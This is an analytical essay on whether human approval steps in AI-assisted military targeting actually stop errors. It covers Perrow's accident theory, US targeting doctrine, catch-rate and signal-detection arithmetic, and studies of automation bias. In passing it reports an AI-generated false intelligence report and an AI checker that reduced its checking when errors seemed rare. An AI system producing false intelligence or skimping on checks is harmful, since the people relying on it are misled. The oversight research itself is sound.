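# Human approval as a buffer in AI-assisted weapons decisions

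## What a buffer is and where human approval sits in a weapons decision

Militaries increasingly use software to find and rank possible targets, and many require a person to approve its recommendations before anyone uses force. The requirement is meant as a safeguard because AI systems make mistakes, and a person who reviews a recommendation before a strike should catch some of them. Does requiring human approval actually keep AI errors from leading to a strike?

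Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that US forces, during the war with Iran, were preparing to board a Chinese ship because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. They based this belief on an entirely false intelligence report that an analyst had produced using AI. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. How it was discovered is not publicly known, so we can't tell from this case which check worked.

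A buffer is anything between two steps of a process that delays, checks or stops what passes, so that a fault in one step does not necessarily reach the next. The approval step should work as a buffer. In this step, a person, called the reviewer, must accept or reject a recommendation before the process continues. The reviewer may be an analyst, an operator, a lawyer or a commander. An approval step is a rubber stamp if the reviewer lets nearly every wrong recommendation through.

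### Perrow on coupling and complexity

This way of thinking about buffers comes from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the theory. Any part of a system can fail, including the design, equipment, procedures and operators, so people build in safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat those safeguards. Perrow calls the result a system accident. It is "normal" in the sense that it is inevitable in the system, even if it is rare.

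Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity: parts sit close together, share common connections and feed back on one another, and operators get only indirect information about what is going on. The other is coupling. In a tightly coupled system one step triggers the next quickly, with little slack in which to catch an error. Perrow lists the marks of each kind:

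| Trait | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Open to change |
| Methods | One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and redundancies | Only those that designers put in | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutions | Few, and designed in | Others turn up by luck |

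A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or tightly coupled without being complex. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow puts weapon systems in the same group.

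Three Mile Island shows how the combination affects the people in charge. Paul Scharre (2016) retells the accident from Perrow's book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and the indicator light for that valve failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Meanwhile, they followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer who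 arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

Perrow claims that only system accidents are inevitable. Accidents caused by the failure of a single component are far more common, and he regards them as preventable. A wrong target recommendation from an old database is closer to a component failure, but coupling still matters because it determines how far the error spreads before somebody can stop it.

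In Perrow's list, loosely coupled systems often have buffers that nobody planned, while tightly coupled systems have only those that somebody deliberately built. His example of building buffers is air traffic control, where rules that keep aircraft apart and narrow lanes for them to fly in made the system less tightly coupled. A required human approval is also a deliberately built buffer. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal, argued that redundancies may do more harm than good. An approval step could do harm in that way if everyone earlier in the process grew careless because they expected a person to check later.

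### What a human step needs in order to be a buffer

An approval step requires attention, time, independent information and the power to refuse. Perrow did not state these requirements himself, but they follow from his list and from what went wrong in that control room.

The reviewer needs time, as the first row of the table shows. If the process cannot wait, the reviewer either answers too late to matter or answers without looking. The reviewer also needs attention, because a person who has an hour but spends it on something else delays the decision without checking it. Attention is also limited. The control room at Three Mile Island had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which indicators to trust.

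Independent information is information about the facts that does not come from the machine under review. Without it, a reviewer can check only whether the recommendation is internally consistent. The danger is a common-mode failure, in which a single fault misleads both the machine and its checker. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, which survived the earthquake and the loss of grid power as designed. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot walls and flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. The generators were nominally separate safeguards, but most of them stood on the same low ground.

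The power to refuse corresponds to whether the order of steps is fixed. If the sequence cannot change, refusing either has no effect or has such serious consequences for the person who refuses that nobody does it.

Human approval works as a buffer only if the reviewer has time, concentration, authority and evidence independent of what the software used. A reviewer who has the first three in full will still approve a strike on the wrong building, in good faith, if the only evidence available is the outdated record that caused the software's error. A reviewer can have more or less of each, so an approval step can be a weak buffer and still be of some use.

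### From detection to strike

Targeting is the military term for choosing targets and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets US doctrine for operations across the services, describes it as a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage. The doctrine predates today's AI systems, but it is easy to see where they enter the cycle.

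Suppose that software sorting through images and intercepted signals flags a building as a rocket store. The building is now a nomination, meaning a target proposed by a person or a program. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and work out what the building does and how striking it would serve the commander's objectives. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts have mistaken its function, intelligence agencies may vet it as a second opinion. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when forces may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

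Planners next choose a weapon. They have long used software models to predict a weapon's effect from the target's size, shape and hardness. Trained staff estimate the harm to civilians. Under the doctrine, a casualty figure alone may not settle the matter, and targets that raise serious enough concerns go up to the secretary of defense or the president. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law. The commander then approves, rejects or amends a list of targets that software may have helped to rank. A unit plans the mission, and its members or their controllers identify the target again before they engage.

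A target therefore passes several reviewers with different powers. The agencies that vet a target cannot block it, because their answers do not limit the commander's authority. Vetting is optional because vetting every target would strain the agencies. The lawyer advises, the board can keep a target off the list, and the commander or a delegate has the authority to strike. Perrow noticed a dilemma that applies here. Tight coupling requires decisions to be made at the center, but complexity requires them to be made by the people closest to the work, because only they can make sense of small things going wrong together. For example, an analyst is more likely than a general to notice that an image is old.

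The reviewers also work from the same material. Staff condense each folder into a brief before the commander decides, and a mistake in the folder can pass through the legal advice and the harm estimate even when everyone does their job properly.

How much time these people have depends on when the target comes up. Deliberate targeting covers planned targets, for which strikes are either scheduled or held ready on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, which staff find or decide to strike during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, because the two differ only in timing.

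Dynamic targeting has its own steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Validation, legal restrictions, the estimate of civilian harm and the approval all fall within the "target" step. The general standards stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about these targets before the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, the sequence can run with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". In Perrow's terms, the same kind of strike on the same kind of target is more tightly coupled when it is dynamic.

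### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy describe a person's position relative to a loop. In Scharre's definitions, a human is *in* the loop when the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. A human is *on* the loop when the machine continues by itself unless a supervisor steps in. A human is *out of* the loop when nobody can supervise the machine and intervene in time.

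Weapons of all three kinds exist. The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, tracks and aims automatically, but an operator must confirm each target before it fires. As of 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode in which the weapon fires without that confirmation and the operator can only interrupt it. The Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one without a person choosing the target.

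The Harpy is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, in which the weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It roughly equates "on the loop" with the operator-supervised category. A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly run a whole mission under supervision, but its users have kept the final decision on each target for the operator.

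A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, serves as one when it recommends targets. According to Keating, it enabled US forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Definitions based on what a weapon does after launch do not readily cover such software, and Just Security says it is unclear how AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would be classified.

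Formally, a decision-support system always has a human in the loop, because the software cannot fire. The phrase is therefore very weak evidence that the human checks anything. Scharre qualifies his definition by assuming that the operator has enough information to make an informed decision, "not merely pro forma approval".

### The circuit-breaker argument

Scharre makes the case for human approval in Perrow's terms. He starts from damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it, which grows with the hazard of the task and the time between failure and correction. An autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones can keep attacking them until it runs out of ammunition. Identical weapons share the same flaw, so a whole fleet can fail at once. If a weapon must wait for approval before each engagement, the operator can stop it after the first bad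 strike by withholding the next approval. The person in the loop "creates a buffer in the system", separating each engagement from the next.

He compares this to stock exchanges. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down nearly 10 percent within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. An article in Defense One (2015) had already proposed similar "human circuit breakers" for autonomous systems.

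In one of Scharre's cases, a person did what the theory requires. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew over Serbia launched a guided weapon at coordinates an operations center had supplied for a mobile radar. The weapons officer was watching the picture from the weapon's infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. No AI was involved, but all four conditions held: the officer was watching, had just enough time, had a source of information other than the coordinates, and had the means to call off the strike.

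The Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the operator accepted the identification, and the aircraft's crew died. Patriot units then went into standby, but nine days later a battery reacted to a false missile track and shot down a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the war. Scharre argues that people failed to prevent the individual errors but kept them from multiplying into mass fratricide. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how a fully autonomous Patriot would have performed. He also counts both shootdowns as cases with a human in the loop, although by his own account the second battery was in an automatic-fire mode and the operator may not have known it.

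The Patriot record shows the difference between an approval step that might stop the first wrong strike and one that might stop only the strikes that follow. Scharre's argument is stronger for stopping later strikes, which depends on seeing the result of one engagement before approving the next. An operator firing one missile at a time can often do that, but a commander who approves a long list of targets in one sitting cannot. For that commander, most of the value of the approval step lies in catching errors before any result comes in.

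Scharre also argues that because people judge differently, thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This holds for people who judge separately, but less well for people who all read the same recommendation, particularly if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Scharre accepts much of this. He expects a human to be in the loop "in name only" unless operators are trained to exercise judgment and work in a culture that holds them responsible.

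The comparison with the stock exchange is also inexact. An exchange's circuit breaker trips when a price falls past a set limit, as more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. A reviewer has no such trigger and has to notice that something is wrong before anything stops.

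## How many errors an approval step can stop

A reviewer can miss a wrong nomination by not really examining it, or by examining it and seeing nothing wrong. Let q be the chance that the reviewer really examines an item, and s the chance that the reviewer spots an error after examining it. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, is then

d = q × s

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them (5 percent) are wrong. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A careful reviewer examines 90 percent of the nominations and spots 80 percent of the errors in them, so the share of errors stopped, d, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This reviewer stops 36 errors and lets 14 through. A hurried reviewer examines 20 percent and spots half the errors in those, so d is only 0.1 and 45 errors get through.

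Because q and s multiply, a low value of either limits the catch rate. Even if training taught the hurried reviewer to spot every error in the items they examine, 40 of the 50 errors would still get through.

Hospitals have a similar step, in which a second nurse checks a drug before a patient receives it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports on simulated emergencies in which this double-check stopped none of the 29 drug errors it could still have stopped. In 14 cases the nurses checked the faulty step and passed it, which is a failure of s. In the other 15 the check apparently never covered the faulty step, which is a failure of q. Low q also occurs outside emergencies. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid preparation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check.

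Neither a signature nor the number of errors that reviewers report reveals q. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general formula. If V items arrive and each has a chance p of being wrong, Vp(1 − d) errors get through, and the institution sees only the Vpd that its reviewers catch. A commander with the careful reviewer would learn of about 36 errors per thousand nominations, and one with the hurried reviewer would learn of about five. The same software would look seven times more reliable to the second commander, who might conclude that it needs less checking.

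### Errors the reviewer cannot see

The errors discussed so far all leave some trace in the reviewer's material. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people who oversee an AI system can detect a problem only if the signs of it are accessible, observable and timely. A common-mode failure, such as when the system and the reviewer rely on the same outdated database, leaves no such signs.

If 30 of the 50 errors (60 percent) can't be seen in the data the reviewer has, they will pass however careful the review is. The careful reviewer catches 72 percent of the other 20, so about 36 errors get through. The catch rate across all 50 falls from 72 percent to 29 percent, although the reviewer is working as well as before.

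Adding a second careful reviewer helps very little. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second catches about four of the visible errors that the first missed, and about 32 still get through. Giving the first reviewer a new source of information would help more. If that source exposed half of the hidden errors, one careful reviewer would let through about 25.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar limit when he tested AI systems as reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the others caught 22 that it missed. For the seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

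Two human reviewers are also unlikely to be fully independent. Nuclear engineers allow for this with THERP, a method for estimating the rate of human error in a sequence of tasks. If a person working alone would miss an error with probability k, THERP's formula for "high dependence" gives a (1 + k)/2 chance that a second person misses an error the first one missed. For the careful reviewer k is 0.28, so the second reviewer would miss 64 percent of the errors the first one missed, and about 34 errors would get through instead of 32. This correction is rough. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original handbook gave no documented basis for its degrees of dependence, which engineers have used for over four decades.

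Two people can miss the same thing because they share a mindset, according to Whaley and Kelly (2012) in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*. A second checker who stands over a colleague's shoulder, knows the colleague well and trusts them is likely to repeat the mistake. Bringing in a different crew or waiting longer may not help, because an organization's culture can preserve the same mindset across crews and over time. The second check becomes independent when new information changes how the checker understands the situation. Experiments on people searching for rare objects fit this account. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not raise detection.

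### The cost of rejecting sound nominations

A reviewer could stop every error, visible or invisible, by rejecting all 1,000 nominations, so any fair account of an approval step must also include wrongful rejections.

In the simpler case with no hidden errors, suppose the careful reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the 950 sound nominations. The reviewer then makes about 48 wrongful rejections and 36 correct ones, so only about 43 percent of rejections are right. Even a 5 percent rejection rate produces this many wrongful rejections because there are 19 sound nominations for every wrong one. If 60 percent of the errors are hidden, the reviewer makes just 14 correct rejections and the share falls to about 23 percent.

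Researchers have measured worse rates than these. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. At those rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 nominations would reject 22 wrong ones and 95 sound ones, so fewer than one in five rejections would be right.

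This can weaken trust in refusals. A commander who looks back at the rejected nominations will find that more than half were sound, and rejecting each of those may have caused a delay or let an enemy launcher escape. The strikes the reviewer rightly prevented are much harder to notice because nothing happened. The commander might understandably start to overrule refusals, or the reviewer might grow reluctant to make them. Either response would lower the catch rate, even though the reviewer's judgment had not worsened.

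Signal detection theory, developed to study how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise, explains the trade-off. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal in an approval step is an error in the nomination. In this model, each nomination raises some doubt in the reviewer's mind. Wrong nominations raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct nominations look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary.

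Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and it depends on the reviewer's skill and evidence. Its usual symbol is d′, which is unrelated to the catch rate d. The threshold, also called the criterion, is the amount of doubt at which the reviewer rejects. It depends on what the reviewer expects and which mistake seems worse.

If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the careful reviewer's sensitivity is about 2.4. In the table, that sensitivity and the 90 percent examination rate stay fixed, and only the threshold changes.

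| Threshold for rejecting | Wrong nominations rejected, of 50 | Sound nominations rejected, of 950 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 9 | 74% |
| Middle (the careful reviewer) | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Low | 43 | 184 | 19% |

By the table's figures, reviewers told to be more cautious stop seven more bad strikes but also reject 136 more sound nominations. A reviewer who already examines nearly everything needs higher sensitivity, meaning better evidence or more skill at reading it, to catch more errors without rejecting more sound nominations.

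*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which only the threshold changed, although the overseers were AI models. When the models saw a record of the procedure behind a piece of work, their ability to detect errors stayed essentially the same, but the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points.

The best threshold for rejecting the AI's advice depends partly on whether the AI or the person is more accurate. In the simulations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improved accuracy when the AI was better than the person, and could reduce it when the person was better. But accuracy gives equal weight to wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. A commander who considers a strike on a family much worse than a missed launcher should want a lower threshold than accuracy alone would suggest, and should expect more wrongful rejections.

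### When errors become rare

q and s are fixed in the model, but both probably fall as the software improves. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for something, such as a weapon in a bag or an abnormality in a medical image. When the thing was rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported it, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Expertise made no reliable difference. Earlier experiments had found that rarity alone could raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

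Reviewers rarely see errors, so a long run of good recommendations should make them more reluctant to call one bad. The effect may be smaller in targeting than in the laboratory. It was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and strike reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that the average shift is too high. Searching a picture is also only part of a targeting reviewer's job.

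Reviewers also have less reason to examine each item when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that checked financial statements. Its instructions set a time of three minutes for looking up a line and a ten-hour penalty for missing an error. Checking every line of a statement took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of the statements contained errors. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a busy person could easily reason the same way.

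Suppose better software cuts the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 10, and the careful reviewer's s drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Five or six errors now get through, compared with 14 before, so the better software is clearly worth having. But the approval step now stops fewer than half of the errors that reach it. If s had stayed at 0.8, only about three would have got through.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used signal detection theory to work out how much an operator adds to a weapon that classifies targets by itself. They measure the operator's contribution as

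H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification, Z is whether the weapon engages, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know Y. It is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the weapon engages, and 1 if the two are independent.

The model assumes an operator who is rational, knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' goals. The operator's contribution falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The contribution is this small because deferring to a much better classifier is rational. Another assumption that favours the operator is that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic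 signature.

However, the ratio measures the operator's influence rather than accuracy. An operator who decided by flipping a coin would score 1, and one who made a single vital refusal in a thousand engagements would score close to 0. A low score shows that the machine determines nearly all the outcomes, but the remaining few might matter most.

### What the catch rate means for coupling

An approval step loosens the coupling between the software and the weapon only to the extent that d is high and the delay leaves enough time to act. With the hurried reviewer, 90 percent of errors reach the next step. With the careful reviewer, 28 percent do, provided each refusal arrives before the strike and somebody obeys it. If half of the careful reviewer's correct refusals came too late, the step would prevent 18 wrong strikes instead of 36. Time also affects the catch rate, because q depends on how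 many minutes the reviewer has for each item.

The model leaves out how much harm each error does. It counts wrongly nominating an empty warehouse the same as wrongly nominating a crowded school, so a reviewer who skims the warehouses and studies everything near a school may prevent more harm than d suggests. The model also treats errors as separate events, but one software fault might produce 30 similar errors, and a reviewer who recognizes the first could halt the rest. The approval step would then be more valuable than its catch rate implies, as in Scharre's argument about circuit breakers.

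Finally, the approval step does not change the number of wrong nominations in the model, although it could in practice if Sagan's argument about redundancy applies. That number would have to rise from 50 to about 179 before as many got past the careful reviewer as would get through with no reviewer, but only to 56 with the hurried reviewer.

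## Why people defer to automated advice

Automation bias can make reviewers examine a nominated target less closely once software has assessed it. This leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, such as approving a strike on a family home that software has labelled a rocket store. An omission error means failing to act because the software gave no alert, such as overlooking an unflagged school beside the target.

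Researchers also write about complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. They disagree about whether it is separate from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments and treated the two as the same for simplicity.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one such experiment. *Automation*, which Skitka wrote for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red.

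Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students who flew with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an announcement, or 41 percent. Students who flew without the aid missed only 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

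The students caught about 35 percent of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they had been warned and had perfectly reliable evidence on the same screen. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. However, they were students with little at stake, and the joystick task took up much of their attention.

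### How deference develops

Deference begins when a reviewer receives a nomination, because the software has already proposed an answer and the reviewer looks for evidence with that answer in mind. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, radiologists saw mammograms on which software had highlighted suspicious areas. The highlighting improved their accuracy when the software was right but led to over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because they focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

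Asking people to judge before they see the automated advice does not fully prevent over-reliance on it. In a study of medical diagnosis, doctors who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's either stuck to their own or, if the AI had agreed with them, trusted it too much afterwards. Judging first is also hard to arrange in targeting, because a nomination already proposes an answer.

People also defer to automated advice because checking it takes more effort than accepting it. Accepting a recommendation takes a moment, while checking it may mean opening other files, comparing dates and working out what a blurred image shows. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias in tasks where the automation's output was hard to verify. But effort can't be the whole explanation, since Skitka's students only had to glance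 at a gauge to check the advice.

A system's good record makes checking it seem even less worthwhile, and first impressions also matter. In another experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. People also tend to transfer what they have learned about one AI to the next, although they seldom assume that one colleague is as reliable as another. A reviewer who has used a good translation program might therefore trust a new targeting program before seeing evidence that it is reliable.

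Finally, people feel that they share responsibility with the automated aid. After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and some students may have been explaining their mistakes after the fact.

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with two-person crews in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The crews made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. People often put less effort into a task when they do it as part of a group. The same problem may arise when an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all review a target, since each can assume that the software and the other two have checked it properly.

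### Experts, training and workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices. It arose when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individually. These findings suggest that professionals defer to automation too, though students in a laboratory may defer more. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. That may be too sweeping, because teaching Skitka's students about commission and omission errors reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors.

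A mammogram experiment shows how much expertise can help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The suggested ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
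|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. In those cases, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment had no group without the ten opening cases, so it can't show how much of the deference came from the good start.

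Romeo and Conti found broad agreement that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. Confidence is less dependable. In a study of doctors reading heart tracings, it predicted accuracy only among those training as cardiologists.

The reviews disagree more about workload. For *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt screened 13,821 papers and analysed 74, focusing on health care. They listed workload, task complexity, time pressure, trust, confidence and experience among the influences on automation bias. Lyell and Coiera found the bias even in single tasks, typically ones that involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, although many researchers believed it occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. They suggested that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks.

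That finding matters for targeting because a reviewer with only one nomination to consider is still at risk of automation bias if that nomination is hard to verify. But the evidence is patchy. Few of the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 participants prescribe medicines with software that sometimes gave wrong alerts or missed real dangers. Participants accepted between 52 and 66 percent of the false alerts, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions seemed to change how much they deferred.

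### Better software and worse checkers

Lyell and Coiera also pointed out that more accurate automation can produce more automation bias, because people trust it more. A person whose aid fails once a month has little reason to watch it as closely as they would watch one that fails every few minutes.

Rarity, as well as trust, makes errors easy to miss. Caruso and colleagues studied the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Better software should trigger this effect because it makes wrong nominations rarer.

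Attention also fades during a long watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. A reviewer may therefore catch fewer errors near the end of a shift than at the start, regardless of how much they trust the software.

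Better software can still reduce wrong strikes even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If an improved system makes half as many errors, a reviewer would have to miss them at twice the old rate to cancel the improvement. The careful reviewer from the earlier example, who missed 28 percent, would have to miss 56 percent. A reviewer who already missed more than half could not cancel the improvement even by missing every error.

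Skitka's experiment shows the same trade-off in practice. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Those with the aid got about 11 more right among the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer right among the other 12. If those gains and losses per event had stayed constant, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on about 20 percent of events. But a worse aid would probably have made people more careful, so the true limit may be higher.

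The aid was right on 88 events, almost exactly the students' own score. The students responded correctly on between five and six of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but made about five mistakes where it was right. Some of those mistakes were probably slips in a busy task rather than deliberate refusals to follow the aid. Even so, the students added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy, despite having better information.

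Lyell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in prescribing, where correct alerts greatly reduced errors and wrong alerts introduced new ones. An organization that introduces decision support can truthfully report fewer mistakes overall even as its human check gets weaker. If the software's accuracy later dropped, for instance because an enemy changed tactics or the fighting moved to a different kind of city, reviewers would face many more errors with habits they had formed when errors were rare.

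### When people reject good advice

People sometimes reject automated advice even when it is correct or more reliable than their own judgment, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In an approval step, it would lead people to wrongly reject recommendations and possibly miss threats. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first, can badly damage trust in a system. Experts may be especially prone to aversion because they have their own established ways of deciding.

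But people's stated attitudes toward automated advice don't reliably predict whether they follow it. In one study, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI lower than advice labelled as human, but still relied on the AI-labelled advice. The students in Skitka's study also underestimated their automated aid but followed it. A commander therefore can't assume that a reviewer who complains about the software is checking its advice.

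Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no general automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed a low algorithmic score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. They deferred selectively, accepting the advice more readily when it matched a prejudice they already held. The same tendency in targeting would weaken human approval as a check most in places where the reviewer already expects to find enemies, and a mistaken target nomination there would look just like the correct ones.

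Deference and aversion both affect the results of experiments that compare people and AI working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 such studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Together they outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

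Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative systems, from 420 papers in total. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

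People who accepted all of a superior AI's advice would perform as well as the AI, so too much deference cannot by itself explain why a person and an AI together would do worse than the AI alone. When the person has the final say, a worse result means that their changes did more harm than good on balance. The same person can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and the ideal reviewer would do less of both.

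These averages undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system will automatically make its decisions better, but they don't settle whether approval steps help in weapons decisions. Results varied greatly between experiments, which covered everything from speed to creative quality, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects in the newer analysis included a comparison with AI alone. The results also measure average performance, while an approval step exists mainly to stop rare and very serious mistakes.

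### Advice in fluent language

Older decision aids gave short alerts or scores, while a language model can explain a recommendation in confident prose and answer questions about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes people defer more, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

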